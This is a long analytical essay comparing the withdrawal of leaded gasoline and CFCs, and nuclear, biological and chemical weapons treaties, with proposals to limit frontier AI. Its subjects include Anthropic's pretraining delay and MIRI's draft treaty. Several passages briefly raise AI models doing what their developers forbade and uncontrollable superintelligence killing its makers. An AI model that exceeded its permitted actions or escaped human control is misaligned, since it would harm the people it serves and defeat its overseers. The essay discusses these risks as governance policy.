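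Small refiners challenged the new rule. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of it and wrote that the evidence would justify banning lead from gasoline altogether. The judges also called EPA "sloppy" for never explaining why protecting health required a limit of 1.10 grams per gallon instead of some other number. The 1985 analysis by Schwartz and colleagues was much more specific. It estimated how much a given cut in gasoline lead would lower blood lead and how many children that would bring below a given level. EPA expected its 1985 limits to prevent almost a million cases of blood lead above 25 micrograms by 1992.

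Regulation also made it possible to detect harm at lower levels. Nearly 80 percent of young American children in the survey had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and 99.8 percent had more than 5, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. Researchers could not easily show that 10 micrograms was harmful when so few children had less. Bridbord and Hanson say these effects could be identified only after the phasedown had begun.

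McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that more than 170 million living Americans had harmful levels of lead in early childhood, meaning above 5 micrograms per deciliter of blood. They also estimated that the population had lost 824,097,690 IQ points, or about 2.6 for each person in the country in 2015. They combined census figures, blood tests and records of gasoline use from 1940 to 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022) in *Half of U.S. adults were exposed to harmful lead levels as kids*. The IQ total is far less certain than a nine-digit figure would normally be, because national blood surveys began only in 1976 and the researchers had to infer older generations' blood lead from gasoline use. It also covers lead from every source, including paint and water pipes.

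### Where the years went

Leaded gasoline took about fifty years to withdraw, counting from the first American limits. Another fifty had already passed since the first deaths.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---:|
| First known deaths to first federal limits | September 1923 to December 1973 | 50 years |
| First federal limits to US ban for road vehicles | December 1973 to January 1996 | 22 years |
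| US ban to the last country | January 1996 to July 2021 | 25 years |

The industry's control of research explains much, but not all, of the wait before 1973. Until 1970 no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards. Bellinger and Bellinger add that doctors were unused to the idea of a disease without symptoms, and that most children with recognized lead poisoning came from families with little money or political influence.

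After 1973 the United States phased out leaded gasoline slowly because old cars stayed on the road and companies fought the rules. The court case over the first limits took 27 months.

Other countries often waited for evidence of their own. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008) examines New Zealand, whose gasoline in 1974 contained more lead than any other country's. In 1983, the year Annest published the American survey, New Zealand's Ministry of Energy advised against acting until a survey of New Zealanders' blood had shown a need. Associated Octel, which supplied the lead, also wanted a survey first. A member of parliament had proposed a law on unleaded gasoline in 1982, but opponents told him that the country had "a remarkably good atmosphere." Meanwhile, the country's only refinery chose new equipment that limited how much unleaded fuel it could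 make. Sales of leaded gasoline ended in 1996, eight years after local studies had linked lead to children's behavior and school performance.

New Zealand was a rich country with good scientists, but poorer countries often had old refineries that could not make enough octane without lead, and governments with little money to rebuild them. Many also had a lot of old cars, whose owners feared that unleaded fuel would wear out the soft valve seats, the surfaces that an engine's valves close against. Lead leaves a deposit that protects them. In 1985, even EPA wanted more information about this wear before deciding on a total ban.

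Companies could also keep exporting the additive after their own governments had restricted it. Octel, which made it in England, renamed itself Innospec in 2006. In 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in American and British courts to bribery. It had paid officials in Indonesia to keep buying tetraethyl lead while the country was planning to phase it out, and officials in Iraq to make sure a competing additive failed a field test.

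In 1996 the World Bank recommended a global phaseout of leaded gasoline, estimating that savings on health care would be more than ten times the cost. Twenty-five African countries agreed on a phaseout plan in Dakar in 2001. The UN's Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, launched in 2002, aimed to end the fuel's use worldwide by the end of 2008. It missed that deadline by more than twelve years, though only a few countries still used leaded gasoline at the end of 2008.

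China, where the government accepted the evidence and controlled the fuel supply, moved much faster. Shanghai began phasing out leaded gasoline in 1997, and a national ban followed in July 2000, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. The share of Shanghai's children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8 percent in 1997 to 25.7 percent a year later.

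### What counts as evidence about AI

AI has no measure that links exposure to harm the way blood lead did for leaded gasoline. Incident reports can show that a model did something its developer had forbidden, and capability tests can show what it is able to do. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. A comment published with it cites CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. A high score is good evidence that a model could help an attacker, but it doesn't predict how many attacks will happen or how much damage they will do. Incident counts are also hard to interpret, because they depend on how many people use the models, how closely people monitor them, and what companies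 choose to disclose.

Catastrophes are even harder to estimate. Researchers could work out the effect of each extra microgram of lead because millions of children had different amounts in their blood. They would have no such range of cases for a loss of control over superintelligence.

The history of lead also suggests that governments don't need that kind of measurement before they act. EPA based its 1973 limits on a significant risk, and warning incidents and capability tests might establish such a risk for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and give the government the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026) supports that power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting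 group AI Futures Project. But he expects the government's decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them.

This reply is persuasive about the standard of proof, but EPA also had a second, undisputed reason to act, which was to protect catalytic converters. Bayway is also a reason not to rely too heavily on warning incidents. The deaths there very clearly showed the danger of concentrated vapor in factories. The companies made the factories safer, and the committee found no grounds to ban the fuel. An AI company might similarly fix the flaw behind an incident, then treat the lack of a repeat as reassurance about a much larger and largely unrelated danger.

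### Ethyl's suspension and Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of the files that contain it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

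Ethyl stopped selling its product after workers had died and several governments had banned it. Anthropic acted before any comparable disaster, which is to its credit, but it gave up less. It kept selling its existing models and delayed only one that did not exist yet. An outside committee decided whether leaded gasoline was safe enough to sell again, even if it relied too much on Ethyl's data. Anthropic set its own standard and will largely judge for itself when it has met that standard, although it has begun working with embedded outside evaluators.

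The delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland reports a median postponement of only two to three days in his group's model of AI progress, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, including much of the work that leads to better models. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can reduce one company's lead without slowing the field much.

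Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, which could have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support its assumptions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The limits on lead in gasoline eventually had both qualities, because they applied to every refiner and had published dates.

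The steps in phasing out leaded gasoline took years, which is a long time in AI. ChatGPT came out four years ago, in November 2022. Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The court fight over the first lead limits took longer than that. The blood survey took four years to carry out and three more to publish, but its findings were still useful because tetraethyl lead had not changed since 1921. A seven-year study of AI would describe models that companies had replaced long before it was published.

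## How CFCs and other cases of restraint compare

Thomas Midgley, who discovered the lead additive, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. General Motors wanted a refrigerant that was neither toxic nor flammable, and CFCs met both requirements. By the early 1970s manufacturers were also using them in air conditioners, foam and spray cans. Like lead, CFCs turned out to be harmful in a way that nobody had tested for. Countries gave up both, but only CFCs were phased out through a treaty.

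### The warning and the treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, which are too stable to break down in the lower atmosphere, drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, and each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, so losing it leads to more skin cancer and cataracts.

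The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, four years after scientists warned that they could damage the ozone layer and before anyone had measured any loss. The ban cost little because pumps and other propellants worked well enough and many shoppers had already switched. Most countries did nothing, and demand for CFCs in cooling, foam and electronics kept growing. In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

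*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* recounts that 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The first version only required members to halve their CFC use by the end of the century, but later revisions ended CFC production in developed countries by 1995 and worldwide by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol.

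DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it promised to stop if the evidence justified it, then argued for a decade that it did not. Around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, it cut back its research on substitutes. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if governments created a market for them, and it supported international limits. In March 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs.

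The science had become stronger by then, but DuPont also had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs. They brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. The original patents had expired, so anyone could make the chemicals, but few companies could afford to develop replacements. DuPont also worried that Congress might restrict American producers alone. The Ethyl Corporation had no comparable replacement for lead to sell, and it opposed the lead phaseout throughout. An AI company would be in DuPont's position only if it had a safer product and expected a ban on the dangerous kind to bring it customers.

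### Trade limits and payments

Having few producers made an agreement easier to reach, but it did not stop new producers from starting up in countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that when some countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise, and production can move to countries that have not agreed to cut it.

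The treaty restricted trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, between members and non-members, so a company that moved abroad to escape the rules would lose its best customers. Barrett argues that such a threat works only if it hurts the target and the countries making it would carry it out. The trade limits on CFCs met both conditions fairly well, since members were giving up the chemicals anyway and lost little by refusing to import them.

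Poorer countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer, because ozone loss was worst near the poles and people with pale skin, who are most at risk of skin cancer, lived mainly in rich countries. Developing countries already had ten more years to meet the limits, and in 1990 the treaty's members created a fund to pay their "agreed incremental costs," the extra expense of complying. The fund left them with little to pay if they joined, and they faced trade restrictions if they didn't.

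The CFC treaty owed its success to favorable conditions as well as clever drafting. Anomaly (2009), discussing Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* in *Book Review*, accepts that the trade penalties mattered. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change put limits on only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. But Anomaly thinks governments wrote the two treaties so differently partly because CFCs had effective, fairly inexpensive substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Governments accept tough penalties more readily when they expect compliance to be cheap. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the harm from CFCs was easy to explain, and that for some influential countries the benefits of cutting them would have justified acting alone.

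The substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and don't damage the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The one that replaced CFCs in car air conditioners warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. The CFC it replaced was several times worse, so the switch still helped the climate. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase down HFCs as well, which they could do because they already had an institution that met regularly. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) lists this sort of flexibility among the main reasons for the treaty's success.

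### Whose restraint counts

Phasing out leaded gasoline needed no binding global treaty because a country that cleaned up its own gasoline kept most of the benefit. A country that cut its CFCs got only a share of the benefit from those cuts, and it benefited from other countries' cuts whether or not it made its own. An intact ozone layer is what economists call a global public good, because nobody can be excluded from its protection and one person's use leaves no less for others.

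Barrett classifies global public goods by how individual countries' efforts combine:

- For a summation good, such as the ozone layer, the total of all contributions matters. A small country that cheats does a little damage.
- For a best-shot good, the largest single contribution matters. American researchers developed the polio vaccines, and then everyone could use them.
- For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution matters. Smallpox could have come back from any one country that failed to eliminate it.

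His later book adds two more types, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces in an essay on superintelligence. One is coordination, such as agreeing on a common technical standard. The other is mutual restraint, which depends on countries not doing something, such as testing or spreading nuclear weapons.

If a single developer's superintelligence could kill everyone, restraint on AI is both a mutual-restraint good and a weakest-link good, and the whole world's safety depends on the least careful developer capable of building it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, takes this view in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), which describes superintelligence built anywhere as a threat to people everywhere. In that case, even a treaty that worked as well as the Montreal Protocol might fail. Around 2018 scientists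 noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer's recovery was delayed only slightly, but a secret project to build superintelligence might not leave time for a correction.

The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eradicate it, because everyone could then stop paying for vaccination. AI could create the opposite incentive, because the last country still developing it would have no competitors. That would strongly tempt any government that thinks it can control the result. Scher replies that a country would gain nothing by building a superintelligence nobody can control, since it would kill its makers too. If every government believed that, none would want to cheat, and a treaty would mostly need to reassure them about each other. So how hard a treaty is to enforce depends heavily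 on what the least worried government believes.

Other views of the risk lead to other classifications. AI Impacts treats the technical problem of making superintelligence safe, taken alone, as a best-shot good, because one country could solve it for everybody. That seems too hopeful unless the other developers also adopt the solution. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a country may not want to share some safety research with a rival, because it also makes models more capable.

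Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that computers have no goals beyond the ones people give them, and that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI much as they regulate cars. If he is right, AI is more like lead than CFCs, and each country can protect its own citizens with its own rules. But some misuse still crosses borders, since a criminal in one country can use a model from another to attack a hospital in a third.

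### Weapons

Neither lead nor CFCs had much military value, so people writing about AI often turn to weapons treaties instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of the lessons are about failure. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international body in charge of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb.

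Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or more countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today. Many of the others rely on an ally's nuclear weapons as a kind of substitute for their own.

Andrea Miotti, a co-author of the 2023 proposal that cited leaded gasoline, takes encouragement from this record in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Miotti notes that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But that is evidence of restraint in using the weapons. Five countries beyond the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes have built them, though South Africa later dismantled its own. The world has survived this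 spread, but if one superintelligence is enough for disaster, a ban could not allow even one exception.

The 1972 ban on biological weapons included no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union joined it, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States had given up its own program in 1969, partly because officials thought that germs were unreliable weapons and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards. Armies mostly had better ways to fight, which made biological and chemical weapons easier to renounce than nuclear ones. This fits the argument of Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, that restraint is easy when a good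 substitute exists.

The table gives a rough judgment of each case.

| Case | Substitute | Concentrated producers | Visible harm | Military value | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Good | Few additive makers, many refiners | Low until blood surveys | Low | Easy: test the fuel |
| CFCs | Good within years | Yes | High after 1985 | Low | Good: plants and air samples |
| Nuclear weapons | Partial: allies' protection | Yes, mostly states | Very high | Very high | Good but intrusive |
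| Biological weapons | Other weapons | No | Moderate | Uncertain | Very poor |
| Chemical weapons | Other weapons | No | High | Limited | Fairly good |
| Frontier AI | Partial | Yes, for now | Incidents, no catastrophe | High | Promising for large data centers, untested |

AI development is concentrated, which makes restraint easier, but AI's military value makes restraint harder. In this it is closer to nuclear weapons than to lead or CFCs, except that private companies build AI and sell it to the public.

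### Technologies that nobody built

Governments have also quietly dropped weapons and machines that don't appear in a list of famous treaties. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected dozens of possible cases. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, had plans for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Of the 31 to 38 countries that considered or started nuclear weapons programs, most stopped.

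Maas warns that cases of restraint are easy to overlook because history books say much more about arms races than about weapons that were never built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Both biases would make restraint look rarer than it is.

The warning is fair, but a long list can also overstate how common restraint is if it counts every cancelled project, because many were bad ideas anyway. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive as well as dangerous, and governments could use missiles instead. Maas accepts that motives are hard to untangle and that AI lacks several features that made past restraint easier. Some abandoned technologies needed decades of work before there was anything to sell, and a single institution could end them by cutting a budget. AI companies sell products at each stage of development, and if one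 company stops, others continue.

### What AI treaty proposals borrow

Advocates of an AI treaty mostly combine parts of these earlier agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the proposals, gives two common reasons for not relying on national law: AI's harms cross borders, and its hardware comes from a global supply chain, so countries need each other's help to check compliance.

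The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. The limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Runs above a hundredth of the limit would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

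The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable. The coalition would offer benefits to countries that joined and could impose sanctions on those that refused, much as the Montreal Protocol combined payments with trade limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by just the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years.

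In his talk, Scher uses the precedents to show that governments have done parts of the plan before, so that nobody can dismiss the idea as absurd. He does not want people to conclude that the whole plan is routine. For example, the plan borrows challenge inspections from the chemical weapons treaty, which lets a member demand a search of a suspicious site in another country. These inspections are a good idea in principle, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

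Scher also lists differences between AI and the earlier cases. People already saw nuclear and chemical weapons as dangerous, but many don't see AI that way. More money is also at stake with AI. He puts the CFC market at about $10 billion around 1987 and Nvidia's market value at $4 trillion in 2025. That exaggerates the gap, because a company's market value reflects many years of expected profits. Nvidia's sales in its 2025 financial year, about $130 billion, are a better comparison, and they are still 13 times the size of the CFC market before adjusting for inflation.

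AI most resembles CFCs in its small number of suppliers. Scher thinks about three factories make the key component of nearly all advanced AI chips, and Miotti points out that one Dutch company builds the machines those factories need. Kaplan objects that a data center might be streaming films or processing orders rather than running AI. This is a good objection to judging data centers from satellite pictures, but a weaker one to the MIRI plan, which would track the specialized chips and put inspectors inside the data centers.

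The advantage may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, examines how governments could lose it and cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a training run at the legal limit could therefore match one that needs 9 to 3,600 times as much computing power today. A kilogram of CFCs, by contrast, does as much damage as it did in 1974. A government can also destroy a stock of CFCs in front of witnesses, but it can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

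Ending the restrictions is another problem that hardly arose with earlier treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight arms and environmental agreements or sets of agreements, including the Montreal Protocol, and finds none that sets criteria for when its purpose has been achieved. Nobody wanted CFCs back once refrigerators worked without them, but many people want more powerful AI, if it can be made safe, and may reject any agreement that looks permanent. Finke suggests limits for a fixed period, during which a new organization would decide what developers must show before the limits are loosened. Countries could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data center has taken.

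### Where agreement stands

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI model anyone may train. Governments have signed declarations, such as the one 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, but these set no binding limits on development. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist, and Miotti sees minimal interest in Washington in international cooperation. Chatham House, the London policy institute, blames the race between the United States and China for holding back the institutions that could manage shared risks.

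Chinese officials have objected to calls to slow down AI. But Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment find that China's technology and policy communities, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical of the idea without rejecting it.

The ozone negotiations were once at a similar stage. In March 1985, governments signed a convention that committed them to research and cooperation but limited no chemicals. Binding limits followed two and a half years later. By then, scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the largest producer had said it could make substitutes.
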